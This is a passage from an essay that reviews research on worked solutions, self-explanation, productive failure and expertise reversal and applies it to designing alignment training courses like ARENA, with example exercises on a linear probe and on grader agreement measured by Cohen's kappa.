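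Stronger students might simply explain more, so these findings don't show that explaining causes learning. Renkl, Stark and colleagues tested whether it does in an experiment on interest calculations, which Atkinson and colleagues describe. Half of the learners had about 15 minutes of training in self-explanation. They heard why it matters, saw someone explain one worked solution, and practised on another with a coach. The other half practised thinking aloud. Everyone then studied further solutions alone. The training increased self-explanation by about two standard deviations and improved scores on problems that differed from the ones studied. On the problems closest to the studied ones, learners who knew little about the topic tended to benefit most.

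Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown got a similar result with people learning to program in LISP, which is closer to what alignment trainees do. Both groups watched a video of a student studying, but only one was explicitly trained in how to explain. That group explained more and wrote better programs.

Renkl's results suggest that working in pairs doesn't achieve the same thing, even though partners have to explain things to each other. Learners who expected to teach someone else did no better, and may have done worse, partly because they felt stressed. When one learner explained solutions to another, the listener tended to learn more. Explainers with some tutoring experience learned as much as the listeners, so the difficulty may be that novices struggle to learn and teach at the same time. A course that relies on pair programming would be wise to teach people how to explain code before expecting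 them to do it.

Barbieri and colleagues may have found smaller effects with prompts because they were comparing different studies, and those that used prompts may also have had harder material or better-supported comparison groups. Prompts look more effective when learners who receive them are compared with learners who don't. In a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, tabulated in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), the effect of prompts was 0.79 for people reading a text, 0.48 for people solving problems and 0.36 for people studying worked solutions.

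Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains from self-explanation on immediate tests, but much weaker evidence of benefits in classrooms or after a delay. The gains were larger when learners had help producing good explanations. The benefit also depends on the content of the solution. In an algebra experiment by Nathan and colleagues, training in self-explanation helped with word problems but not with routine manipulation of equations, where there is little to explain. These results support asking a few good questions at the steps that contain an idea, and giving learners some practice in answering them, but not adding a prompt after every line of code.

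The other remedy is to leave gaps in the solution. Stark replaced parts of worked solutions with blanks and told learners whether they had filled them in correctly. These learners explained more, spent less time rereading, and were better at applying the methods to new problems than learners who had the complete solutions. An earlier experiment by Paas found no difference between complete and incomplete solutions, though he was mainly studying something else.

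*Fading* extends this idea over several problems. The learner first sees a complete solution, then one with a step missing, then one with more missing, until they are solving the whole problem. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues (2009) used fading to answer critics of this research, who had suggested that worked solutions look good only because the comparison groups get no help. They compared a computer tutor, which supports students while they solve problems, with a version of the same tutor that included faded solutions. In the first experiment, students with the faded solutions reached about the same level of skill and understanding in less time. They also learned more efficiently in the second experiment.

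The critics were partly right, because when learners already had good support, worked solutions mostly saved them time. But saving time matters in a course like ARENA, which has only a week for each major topic.

### A linear probe in three versions

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activity. Suppose a trainee wants to know whether GPT-2 small represents true statements differently from false ones. They run the model on a list of statements and, for each one, save the 768 numbers that represent the last token at some layer. A very simple probe averages these numbers separately for the true and false statements, then classifies a new statement by which average its numbers are closer to.

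The trainee first studies the complete solution:

```
def fit_probe(acts, labels):
    # acts: one row of numbers per statement
    # labels: 1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one
    mean_true = acts[labels == 1].mean(0)
    mean_false = acts[labels == 0].mean(0)
    # the direction that leads from "false" to "true"
    direction = mean_true - mean_false
    # the boundary is halfway between the two averages
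    threshold = direction @ (mean_true + mean_false) / 2
    return direction, threshold

def predict(acts, direction, threshold):
    return acts @ direction > threshold
```

For example, with two numbers per statement instead of 768, the average might be (5, 2) for true statements and (3, 2) for false ones. The direction is then (2, 0) and the threshold is 8. A typical true statement scores 2 × 5 = 10, above the threshold, and a typical false one scores 2 × 3 = 6, below it.

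Two questions are worth adding here: why the threshold isn't zero, and which statements the trainee should use to measure the probe's accuracy. The answer to the second is statements that weren't used to fit the probe. With 768 numbers per statement and only a hundred statements, the direction can fit accidental patterns so well that the probe may score highly on its training data even if the labels are random.

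**One step missing.** The next exercise uses a new property, such as whether a film review is positive, so that the trainee can't simply copy from memory. The program is the same except for one line:

```
    threshold = ______
```

If a trainee sets the threshold to zero, the typical scores of 10 and 6 are both above it, so the probe puts every review in the same class. That mistake shows the trainee what the threshold is for. A later version of the exercise could also leave out the direction.

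**Only the tests.** Finally, the trainee gets a third property and the names of three functions to write: `fit_probe`, `predict` and `evaluate`, which reports the probe's accuracy. The tests use invented data with a known answer:

- The probe must correctly classify new points from two well-separated clusters.
- Adding the same amount to every number in the data must leave the predictions unchanged. A threshold fixed at zero fails this test.
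- When the labels are random, `evaluate` must report an accuracy of about 50%. Code that scores the probe on its own training data will report much more.

By now the trainee is solving the whole problem, but with two earlier solutions to draw on. The last two tests also catch conceptual mistakes that would otherwise produce a plausible plot and a wrong conclusion. But passing all three tests doesn't show whether the probe has found truth or something correlated with it, such as familiar wording. It also doesn't show that the model uses this information. A good worked solution would raise both points and include an experiment to address each.

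### How ARENA's exercises provide solutions

ARENA's material contains most of these elements, but generally in a different order, with the complete solution coming last for the trainee. Callum McDougall writes the full, working code first, then looks for parts he can turn into exercises. As he explains in *How ARENA course material gets made*, the comments he writes for students also help him see which chunks are small enough to make a good exercise.

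Research on worked solutions supports putting an explanation next to the code it explains. In an experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller, geometry students studied worked solutions that required them to match a diagram with a separate block of text. They gained no advantage and were slower on the test than students who had solved the problems themselves. When the researchers moved the text into the diagram, worked solutions were better again. An uncommented code solution explained in a separate lecture could cause the same problem.

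Trainees decide when to open the solutions. *ARENA in 12 weeks*, an unofficial plan for part-time study groups without teaching assistants, allows anyone who is stuck to read the solution, but they must then work it out again themselves. This guards against passive reading, though a trainee may still reproduce the code from memory without understanding it.

Solving a different problem of the same kind would be a better check of what someone learned from a worked solution. Trafton and Reiser tested this pairing of solutions and similar problems with LISP programming. One group alternated between six worked solutions and six similar problems, while another studied all six solutions before solving all six problems. The group that alternated solved the test problems faster and more accurately. This supports putting a short worked solution before each ARENA exercise, rather than giving a long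 demonstration in the morning followed by a day of coding.

Some newer exercises deliberately start with the hard part. *New ARENA material* describes a set on attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence one another and the model's output. Trainees first write the code themselves, including functions that measure each feature's influence on the next and code that removes unimportant features. They then learn to use `circuit-tracer`, a library made for this work. Having built a simple version, they should better understand what the library does and where it might go wrong.

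Fading would keep that benefit but change how trainees begin. They would first see a complete graph for a very small model, with one connection's calculation written out in full. They would next compute a second connection themselves, and then write the code for a whole graph. Since ARENA's trainees already have hints and teaching assistants, the experiments with the computer tutor suggest that they would finish sooner rather than understand more. The course could use the saved time for the final project, or for problems whose solutions nobody has written yet.

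## The case for a failed attempt followed by teaching

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, agrees with Sweller that novices need a clear explanation of the accepted solution, but he thinks it should come second. In his design, productive failure, learners first spend at least one lesson working on a problem they don't yet have the tools to solve.

### Inventing a measure of consistency

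In Kapur's best-known task, printed in full in *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023), teenagers are asked to help a football club choose a striker. They see how many goals three players scored in each of 20 seasons and have to invent a formula for consistency. All three players average 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so the mean and range can't distinguish them.

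One common attempt is to add up the changes from each season to the next, ignoring whether they go up or down:

| Player | Average | Worst and best season | Total season-to-season change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arwen | 14 | 9 and 19 | 84 | 2.6 |
| Backhand | 14 | 9 and 19 | 54 | 2.4 |
| Right | 14 | 9 and 19 | 91 | 3.4 |

This total makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right, because Arwen's good and bad seasons alternate. But sort Arwen's 20 scores from lowest to highest and the total drops from 84 to 10, although he has scored exactly the same goals. The standard deviation avoids this problem by comparing every season with the player's own average:

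$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of goals in season *i*, *x̄* is the player's average and *n* is the number of seasons. Squaring stops good and bad seasons from cancelling out. Dividing by *n* allows a fair comparison between long and short careers, and the square root turns the result back into goals.

In *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011) tried the task with 74 boys aged 14 and 15 at a school in Singapore. One class of 39 spent two 55-minute lessons on it in groups of three, without help. The groups averaged about seven solutions each, but no group found the standard deviation. In the next two lessons, the teacher compared their solutions with one another and then taught the standard deviation. The other class, of 35, had the same teacher and the same number of lessons, but the teacher explained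 the standard deviation at the start. These students solved more practice problems and had homework.

Both classes then took a test, with each type of question marked out of 10. They scored almost the same on calculating a standard deviation (8.70 for the class that tried first and 8.69 for the class taught first). The class that tried first scored higher on comparing sets of data (7.39 to 5.97) and much higher on explaining what was wrong with flawed measures of spread (6.12 to 3.01).

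That last gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in a few lessons, and there are two good reasons to treat it cautiously. The researchers compared two whole classes, so the gap includes any other difference between them. The class that tried first had also just spent several lessons inventing and discussing flawed measures, which is very close to what the question required.

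In a further experiment with 57 students, the class taught first got a better lesson. The teacher explained ten features of the standard deviation, such as why each deviation has to be measured from a fixed point. The class that tried the problem first still scored higher on questions about flawed measures, 4.44 against 3.55, but the gap was smaller than before, and the classes did not differ significantly on the other types of question. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from a thin explanation in the class taught first, though some of it remained when the explanation was good.

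Kapur's 2012 experiment, with 133 students at a Singapore school, had a similar result. According to Kapur and Roll, students who tried first understood the concept better. They also did better on a related problem that no student had been taught to solve, which was to convert scores from different scales to a common scale. The groups that invented more solutions also learned more, although this might be because more able students do more of both.

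### Why an attempt might prepare people to learn

Loibl, Roll and Rummel reviewed designs of this kind in *Towards a Theory of When and How Problem Solving Followed by Instruction* and proposed three ways an attempt could help.

A failed attempt makes learners recall what they already know. Students working on the football task try averages, ranges and graphs, so these are fresh in their minds when the teacher starts. The attempt also shows them what they don't know, for example when a formula ranks the players in an order that looks wrong. It also helps them notice the important features of the accepted solution. A student who has added up season-to-season changes has a reason to care that the standard deviation measures distance from the average, which someone who hasn't tried the problem may take for granted.

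Kapur and Bielaczyc use the first of these points to answer Sweller's argument about cognitive load. They argue that working memory is limited only for new information, and that students who build attempts from familiar ideas are mostly using what they already know. That would explain how students can produce seven solutions, but it doesn't show that they have enough working memory left to learn from them.

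The evidence on gaps in knowledge is less favourable. In *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, Loibl and Rummel suggest that an attempt may give students only a general sense that something is missing, and that they can find out what it is when a teacher compares their solutions with the accepted one. If so, the content of the lesson matters at least as much as the struggle before it. A later experiment supports this. In *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (2020), Loibl, Tillema and colleagues found that delaying the teaching alone did not improve students' understanding of the concept, and that students taught first were better at the procedure.

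### A lesson on agreement between graders

Kapur and Roll say that designing a good task usually takes two or three rounds of revision. Learners should be able to make gradual progress without a flash of insight, try several approaches and see for themselves when an answer looks wrong. The calculations should be light. Keeping some features of the data constant, as the football task does with the average and the range, also helps because it pushes learners towards the feature that matters. The teacher should tell learners beforehand that they will struggle and that this is normal.

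Few alignment exercises fit this description as they stand, but it isn't hard to design one. Researchers who test AI systems often use one model to grade another's responses, and they need to know how well the grader agrees with people. Suppose people have read 100 responses and judged 10 of them harmful. Trainees see how three automated graders did on the same responses and have to invent a score for how good each one is:

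| Grader | Harmful responses flagged (of 10) | Harmless responses flagged (of 90) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 90% |

Grader A is useless because it never flags anything, yet it agrees with people as often as the other graders do. Trainees will probably try scoring each grader by the share of harmful responses it caught, which gives 0%, 50% and 100%. This looks much better until someone realizes that flagging everything would also score 100%. They might then subtract the false alarms, or average two percentages, and find another grader for which the new score is also misleading.

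After 40 minutes, the teacher puts the attempts on the board and asks what the useless graders have in common. The answer is that they agree with people no more often than chance would produce. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, builds this in:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the grader assigned the same number of flags at random. Grader B and people each flag 10% of the responses, so by chance both would flag a response 1% of the time and both would pass it 81% of the time. That makes *p*ₑ = 0.82 and κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. Grader C scores 0.62, while grader A and a grader that flags everything both score 0.

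A worked solution could teach the same formula in ten minutes. The longer lesson is worth the time only if trainees end up better at spotting misleading percentages in other evaluations. Kapur claims this kind of benefit for his design.

### The 2021 meta-analysis

In 2021 Kapur and Tanmay Sinha combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies, which had more than 12,000 participants according to Kapur and Roll. Each comparison tested problem-first teaching, in which learners attempt a problem before the lesson, against instruction-first teaching. On tests of concepts and transfer, problem-first teaching had an average advantage of *g* = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), so the average learner who tried first did better than about 64% of those taught first. The effect was 0.40 for transfer alone and 0.33 for concepts alone, which is too close to conclude that they differ.

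For learning procedures, neither order had a clear advantage. The average effect over 51 comparisons was −0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.15. This gives no reason to think that failing first helps someone who only needs to learn how to use a library or write a training loop.

Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better when the teaching came first (*g* = −0.09), but the estimated benefit of attempting the problem first rose with age. Undergraduates did not differ significantly from the other groups. The estimate for postgraduates and professionals, who are most like alignment trainees, rests on so few comparisons that Sinha and Kapur ask for more studies before drawing conclusions. In their earlier review, *When Productive Failure Fails* (2019), they found 95 comparisons, of which 16 involved undergraduates and only three postgraduates or professionals.

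The meta-analysis also gives intervals beside some of these subgroup averages, and they are easy to misread. The interval for young children, −0.92 to −0.16, doesn't include their average of −0.09. It presumably describes the difference between young children and everyone else, so it can't show how precise their average is.

Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics. Problem-first teaching had moderate advantages in these and most other subjects. Domain-general skills, which apply in any field, were an exception. Learners acquired these skills, such as changing one factor at a time in an experiment, slightly better when the instruction came first. One possible reason Sinha and Kapur mention is that a pupil who runs a badly designed experiment still gets a result, and nothing in it shows that the design was bad.

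Many of the studies left out elements that Kapur considers essential. The teacher built on the learners' own attempts in fewer than half of the comparisons. In studies that followed Kapur's design more closely, the effects ranged from 0.37 to 0.58.

The 2019 review has a simple count that illustrates this. It sorted 60 comparisons with instruction-first teaching by whether the lesson used the learners' solutions:

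| | Problem-first better | No significant difference | Instruction-first better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson built on learners' solutions | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Lesson did not | 13 | 11 | 7 |

The support for discussing what people tried is weaker than it looks, because the studies that followed Kapur's design closely were mostly the ones without random assignment. In the meta-analysis, the 81 comparisons that used random assignment and changed only the order of the activities met an average of 32% of the design's criteria. The other 85, which mostly compared whole classes that could also differ in their teachers or materials, met 77%. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell whether following the design closely produced better results or those studies just had weaker controls. The studies without random assignment had somewhat larger effects, but the difference was not statistically significant.

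In studies that lasted several days, learners gained more when they made their attempts in groups, but in studies that lasted a few hours, working alone was associated with larger effects. A course like ARENA, which might spend a morning on such an exercise, would be closer to the short studies.

*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a working paper, combined 118 comparisons of different ways to prepare for a lesson. The paper reports that giving learners hints or other support during the attempt made almost no difference on average (*g* = −0.08, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.04). A trainee who is completely stuck can therefore have a hint with little risk of spoiling the exercise.

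### Why the corrected estimate of 0.87 is not credible

Sinha and Kapur also give a much larger estimate of the true effect on concepts and transfer, 0.87, after correcting for publication bias. They describe this as a reason for more confidence, but it should make readers less confident. Striking results are easier to publish than dull ones, so correcting for this usually makes an average smaller, but here the correction more than doubled the average.

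The method, called a *p-curve*, discards every result that isn't statistically significant, then estimates the true effect that would best explain the pattern among the rest. This is reasonable if all the studies measure roughly the same effect, but the estimate can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose attempting a problem first has no effect in half of all studies and an effect of 0.8 in the other half. The true average is 0.4, but with 50 people in each group, nearly all the significant results in favour of problem-first teaching will come from the second half, so a p-curve will give an estimate close to 0.8.

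The studies of problem-first teaching clearly differ, since the effect depends on the learners' age and the design of the lesson. Sinha and Kapur's other check for publication bias found no sign of missing studies, which leaves little to correct. The correction for publication bias in the working paper on hints is even stranger, because it turned an average of −0.08, very slightly in favour of giving learners support, into 0.55 in favour of giving them none. The same paper gives a 99% probability that the two approaches differ by less than 0.2, which contradicts the corrected figure.

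The plain average of 0.36 is a better guide, but a wider search might well have found a smaller advantage. Sinha and Kapur searched only among papers that cited at least one of five articles by Kapur, and researchers who compared the same two orders for unrelated reasons might never have cited him. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, mention two such experiments, by Leppink and colleagues and by Van Gog and colleagues, in which people learned more when they studied an example before solving a problem than when they did the reverse.

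### Experiments in which teaching first won

Ashman and colleagues argue that few studies of productive failure change only the order of the activities. Studies that do may teach the comparison group in an unrealistic way. In one of Kapur's experiments, for example, students who had learned the correct method then had to spend a long time solving a single problem in several ways.

Their own experiments avoid this. They taught 64 Australian pupils aged about 10 to work out which light bulb saves the most energy. One bulb might use 30 joules a second and give out 15 joules of light, while another uses 20 and gives out 12. Many children pick the first because it is brighter, but it converts only 50% of its energy into light, while the second converts 60%.

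The researchers randomly split the pupils into two groups. One group spent 15 minutes on problems while the other read about an unrelated topic. Both groups then attended the same 25-minute interactive lecture and swapped tasks afterward. Six days later, pupils who had heard the lecture first scored an average of 24.7 out of 35 on similar problems, compared with 17.6 for those who had tried the problems first, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. They also scored higher on transfer problems, 11.4 compared with 8.3 out of 28, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

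Ashman and colleagues expected the advantage of teaching first to grow with the number of things a pupil has to keep in mind at once, which they call *element interactivity*. By their count, the bulb problems had eight elements. For a second experiment, with 71 pupils, they raised the number to twelve by giving the heat each bulb produced, so that pupils had to subtract to find the light. This time, pupils taught first did significantly better on both kinds of problem, by 31.1 to 21.4 out of 48 on similar problems and by 15.2 to 10.2 out of 27 on transfer problems.

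These are cleaner experiments than Kapur's classroom studies, and the gaps are large. But the pupils were in the age group for which Sinha and Kapur also found no benefit from trying first. They worked alone for only 15 minutes, and although the lecture covered common mistakes, it did not build on what each pupil had written. So the results are good evidence against asking children to start with a page of hard calculations, but weaker evidence about adults who discuss their attempts with a teacher.

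Glogger, Kappich and colleagues did study adults in *Inventing Prepares Learning Motivationally, but a Worked-out Solution Enhances Learning Outcomes*, an experiment that varied what people did before the teaching. The researchers gave 42 student teachers four extracts from pupils' learning journals. A randomly chosen half of the teachers had 15 minutes to invent criteria for judging how well the pupils had reflected on a lesson. The other half spent the same time studying a fictitious experienced teacher's criteria and ratings. Then everyone worked through the same computer-based lesson at their own pace.

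The inventors were more aware of gaps in their knowledge, as Kapur would predict, and more curious and interested. But they learned less. On a final test of judging new extracts, they averaged 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, while those who had studied the worked solution averaged 3.8, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. Inventors who came up with worse criteria tended to do worse on the test.

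The group with the worked solution had one clear advantage because it saw the correct criteria both before and during the lesson. It also spent longer on the most relevant part, about 10.5 minutes compared with 8, though one might have expected the curious group to spend longer.

*Inventing a Solution vs. Studying a Worked Solution* (Eldridge, 2017) describes a second experiment by the same group, with 40 eighth-graders who had to invent a measure of how crowded buses of clowns were. Only 28% succeeded, compared with 80% in an earlier study with a similar task. Pupils who had studied a worked solution instead did better on the hardest transfer problem, which asked for a measure of the stiffness of trampoline fabric.

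The result reversed when pupils had more practice at inventing. Glogger-Frey, Gaus and Renkl (2017), in *Learning from direct instruction*, randomly assigned 99 eighth-graders either to invent solutions to two problems or to study worked solutions to both, before a lecture on ratios in physics. The inventors did better on transfer, as Ashman and colleagues acknowledge. Inventing may be a skill that people need to practise before they benefit from it. If so, trying a single exercise of this kind in a course would not show whether the method works.

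Results for university students are also mixed. Ashman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cook in which biology undergraduates learned statistical methods better when they studied worked examples before the teaching than when they attempted problems before it. In a Canadian biology course described in Learning and the Brain's *Is Failure Productive?*, students who had tried problems first did better on the next major test than students who had done other active exercises. By the final exam, the advantage remained only for the weaker students.

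### Where the two sides agree

Kapur's and Sweller's camps have moved closer together than their papers' titles suggest. Both want teachers to explain the accepted solution to novices. Kapur and Roll don't recommend failure for learning procedures, and they advise teachers to save it for three to five important concepts a semester. Ashman and colleagues accept that trying first may help when the material has few interacting parts. In *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, Zhang and Sweller (2024) likewise suggest that the use of investigations should depend on the subject's complexity, which depends partly on how much the students already know. Chen and Kalyuga (2019) also think complexity may explain why the two research traditions keep getting different results, in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*.

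This compromise is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Ashman and colleagues did not test any simple material. *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, by Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga, compared both orders at low and high complexity, using questions about concepts, and found no difference at either level. It's also hard to count interacting elements in advance when the count depends on what each learner knows. Unless researchers fix the count before an experiment, they can explain any result by calling the material simple or complex afterwards.

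Course designers can still use what the two camps agree on. Both could accept the grader exercise as an opening task, since it has three rows of small numbers and one idea to discover. Asking someone to find an induction head before they know how to read a model's attention weights would be a much worse opening task. It makes more sense to teach them to read the weights first, then leave the concept as an open question.

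### Learning from someone else's failure

If failed attempts are useful mainly because a teacher can compare them with the right answer, perhaps trainees don't need to make the attempts themselves. Showing them ten failed attempts by other people would be quicker and less discouraging than waiting for them to fail.

Kapur and Bielaczyc tested this with 54 students, again in two whole classes. One class invented its own measures of consistency, as before. The other spent the same two lessons studying and ranking seven measures that earlier students had invented and the researchers had rewritten to be easy to follow. Both classes then had the same lesson on the standard deviation. The class that invented measures did better at explaining flaws, by 4.77 to 3.44 out of 10, and at a transfer question, by 7.50 to 5.08. The classes did not differ significantly in calculation or data analysis.

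Controlled experiments have produced conflicting results about this advantage. In one that Kapur published in 2014, students who tried the problem themselves understood the concept better than students who evaluated other people's failed solutions, though both groups did better than students taught first. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel tested their suspicion that the evaluators understood less because they saw only the finished solutions and not the thinking behind them. They randomly assigned German students aged about 16 to three groups and used a version of the football task. One group tried to solve it for 45 minutes, another watched a recording of a student thinking aloud while producing six wrong solutions, and the third saw only the six solutions. Within a week, everyone had a lesson that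 explained the strengths and weaknesses of typical attempts before introducing the accepted measure.

The 173 students in the final analysis averaged 2.24 out of 7 on questions about the concept if they had tried for themselves, 2.52 if they had seen the wrong solutions and 3.03 if they had watched the other student at work. Watching was significantly better than trying, mainly among students who had done well on a test of earlier material. The scores are low and the test had only four questions on the concept, so the exact sizes of the gaps aren't reliable. No group was taught first, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three activities was worth doing.

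The same researchers' other studies also give little reason to insist that students make the failed attempt themselves. In *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020) found that studying examples of failure prepared students well for the lesson, but that watching the whole process was no better than seeing the results. It helped if students thought the person in the example was similar to them. *Productive versus vicarious failure* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2022) found that trying a problem and watching someone else try it prepared students equally well.

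However, studying other people's mistakes generally helps only a little. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers that compared studying wrong solutions with studying correct ones or solving problems. The average advantage of wrong solutions was statistically significant but small (*g* = 0.136). At that size, the average learner who studied wrong solutions would do better than about 55% of the comparison group. The benefit was larger when the material explained the errors or asked learners to explain them.

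Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reached a similar view after reviewing 40 studies. According to UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for university teachers, they found that the benefits depend on prompts and feedback, task difficulty and what learners already know. In many of these studies, learners had already had a lesson on the correct method, so the results don't directly show what happens when people see a failed attempt before they know the answer.

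Alignment trainees can study many failed attempts, including entries to ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge. A mentor could give trainees several rejected proposals, ask what is wrong with each, and then go through ARC's counterexamples. A list of refuted ideas with no explanation would probably teach much less.

### Problems that no lesson follows

In nearly all these experiments, a teacher or a computer program eventually explains the answer, and the test measures how well people understand it. A trainee who spends a month on the Collatz conjecture, as Wentworth recommends, won't get that explanation. Kapur told Education Week (2024) that students don't do better when teachers and materials fail to guide them through exploring and struggling. Kapur and Roll also stress that the attempts are effective when direct instruction follows.

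Metcalfe et al. (2024) cite a meta-analysis by Alfieri and colleagues in which discovery learning had limited success without feedback, but worked much better when learners got explanations, worked examples or other support. They also cite a study in which people who made a mistake on a test and received no correction rarely came up with the right answer when they took the test again.

Wentworth could reply that he wants trainees to acquire habits they can use on other problems, rather than learn the answer to one. The closest result in the 2021 meta-analysis is a slight advantage for instruction-first teaching of domain-general skills, but this can't settle the matter. In Sinha and Kapur's 2019 review, only two of 95 comparisons dealt with such a skill, and both concerned changing one factor at a time. Learners in both orders also received instruction, and none of these studies compared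 adults who had worked on an unsolved problem with adults who had done something else.

A mentor can sometimes offer part of a lesson even when the answer is unknown. ARC's judges could describe a case in which a proposal would fail, even though they could not tell entrants how to build a truthful reporter. If the judge is right, this feedback may stop people from repeating a mistake, but it lacks the comparison with a correct solution that Loibl and Rummel think learners need to see exactly what they were missing.

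A mentor who wants to give the whole lesson can set a question from a published paper that the trainees haven't read, and go through the paper's answer with them the next morning.

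## How the right amount of guidance changes with knowledge

How much working memory a task takes depends on what the learner already knows, so a worked solution that helps one trainee may hold back another. *Expertise reversal* is the finding that guidance that helps novices becomes less helpful, or even harmful, as they learn more about the subject. John Sweller, whose earlier experiments had supported the use of worked solutions, was one of the psychologists who established it.

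### Why an explanation can get in the way

Suppose a trainee has fitted many linear probes, but always writes the final rule the way her machine-learning course did. She multiplies the inputs by a set of weights, adds a constant *b*, and answers "true" if the total is above zero. She then opens a worked solution that compares a score with a threshold instead. She has to work out that the solution's `direction` is her set of weights and that *b* is the threshold with its sign flipped. She spends several minutes confirming that the two rules are the same and gains no new skill from doing so.

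Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains why guidance can help a novice but hinder a more knowledgeable learner. Someone who knows a method draws on memory to decide what to look at next. A worked solution can stand in for that knowledge when a novice lacks it. A learner who has both the knowledge and the worked solution must hold them in working memory together and match them up, which leaves less capacity for anything new. The problem is worst when the learner can't ignore the guidance, as with a voice talking over a diagram.

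Other explanations are possible. In an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, readers who knew little about a scientific topic learned more from a text with added explanations, while readers who knew more did better with a text that left gaps. McNamara's team thought the gaps had made the second group read more actively. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers from Learning and the Brain, suggests that too much support may also make knowledgeable students feel less in control. Kalyuga points out that in similar experiments, knowledgeable learners rated the shorter materials as less demanding, which fits his account better than McNamara's. But these accounts could all be true, and they suggest different remedies. A course should cut the added explanation if the problem is overlap, but could keep it and add a question if the problem is passive reading.

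### The same apprentices before and after training

Most studies of expertise reversal compare people who know a lot about a topic with people who know little. The two groups may also differ in ability or interest. In 2001, Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller avoided this problem by following the same trade apprentices as they learned.

The apprentices were learning about relay circuits, which use electrically operated switches to control a machine. Some studied worked solutions and others solved problems. Everyone then had the same intensive training, and the researchers compared the two methods again on harder material. The apprentices wrote programs for the circuits in one experiment, and in the other they wrote switching equations, which describe the combinations of switches that let current through. A related study from the same year compared worked solutions with exploration, in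 which trainees designed their own circuits on a screen and wrote equations for them.

Kalyuga's review gives the effect sizes, where a positive number means that worked solutions did better:

| Task | Alternative to worked solutions | Before intensive training | After intensive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Writing equations | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
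| Writing equations (related study) | Exploring | 0.69 | −0.33 |

Only the related study shows a full reversal, in which worked solutions start ahead and finish behind. Worked solutions lost most of their advantage for writing programs but never fell behind. The apprentices who wrote equations already knew something about the task, and neither method was clearly better until further training put problem solving ahead.

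The samples were small, with 24 apprentices in each of the first two experiments and 17 in the third, so the consistent direction of change is better evidence than any single number. An earlier study by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller found the same pattern with wiring diagrams. Written explanations inside the diagrams gave beginners an advantage of 1.89 on a fault-finding test, but after training, the plain diagrams had an advantage of 0.88.

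Another way to rule out differences in ability is to decide at random who becomes knowledgeable. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment that did this with 93 students learning statistics. Some got an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations, which made them the "experts", and the others got a plainer version. A computer program then taught both groups, with or without explanations. The reversal appeared on the transfer test, but not on the memory test.

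### What the 2025 meta-analysis implies for a mixed cohort

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations better with less.

The reversal was strongest in higher education, which is encouraging for its use with alignment trainees. It was weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools. Much of an alignment course resembles the technical subjects where the effect is larger, but arguing about whether a safety proposal would work may be more like the humanities.

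The eLearning Coach, a site for course designers, draws attention to the finding that helping novices has a stronger effect than withholding help from experts. Too little guidance therefore costs a novice slightly more than too much guidance costs someone who knows the topic. A designer who has to teach everyone the same way can work out where the balance lies. If *p* is the share of novices in the group, full guidance is better on average when

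$$0.505\,p > 0.428\,(1-p)$$

which is true when *p* is above about 46%. So with no information about a cohort, a designer should lean towards guidance, but only just. In a group that is half novices, guiding everyone beats guiding nobody by an average of just 0.04 standard deviations.

Matching the method to the person helps more. In the same group, giving the knowledgeable half more freedom while continuing to guide the novices would add about 0.21 to the average. A placement test that put 80% of each half in the right place would still add about 0.12, but one that was right less than 54% of the time would lower the average. These figures assume that the averages from the meta-analysis apply to the cohort, and they leave out people in the middle, for whom the choice probably matters less.

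An overall average can hide this. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) taught 185 introductory engineering students to analyse electrical circuits in one of three ways: a worked solution before each practice problem, the problem before the solution, or fading. There was no overall difference between the three. But students who had scored low on an earlier test did best with the solution first, and those who had scored high did best with the problem first. Kalyuga calculated the gap between these two orders as 0.33 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. A teacher who tried both orders on a mixed class and compared only the averages would conclude that the order didn't matter.

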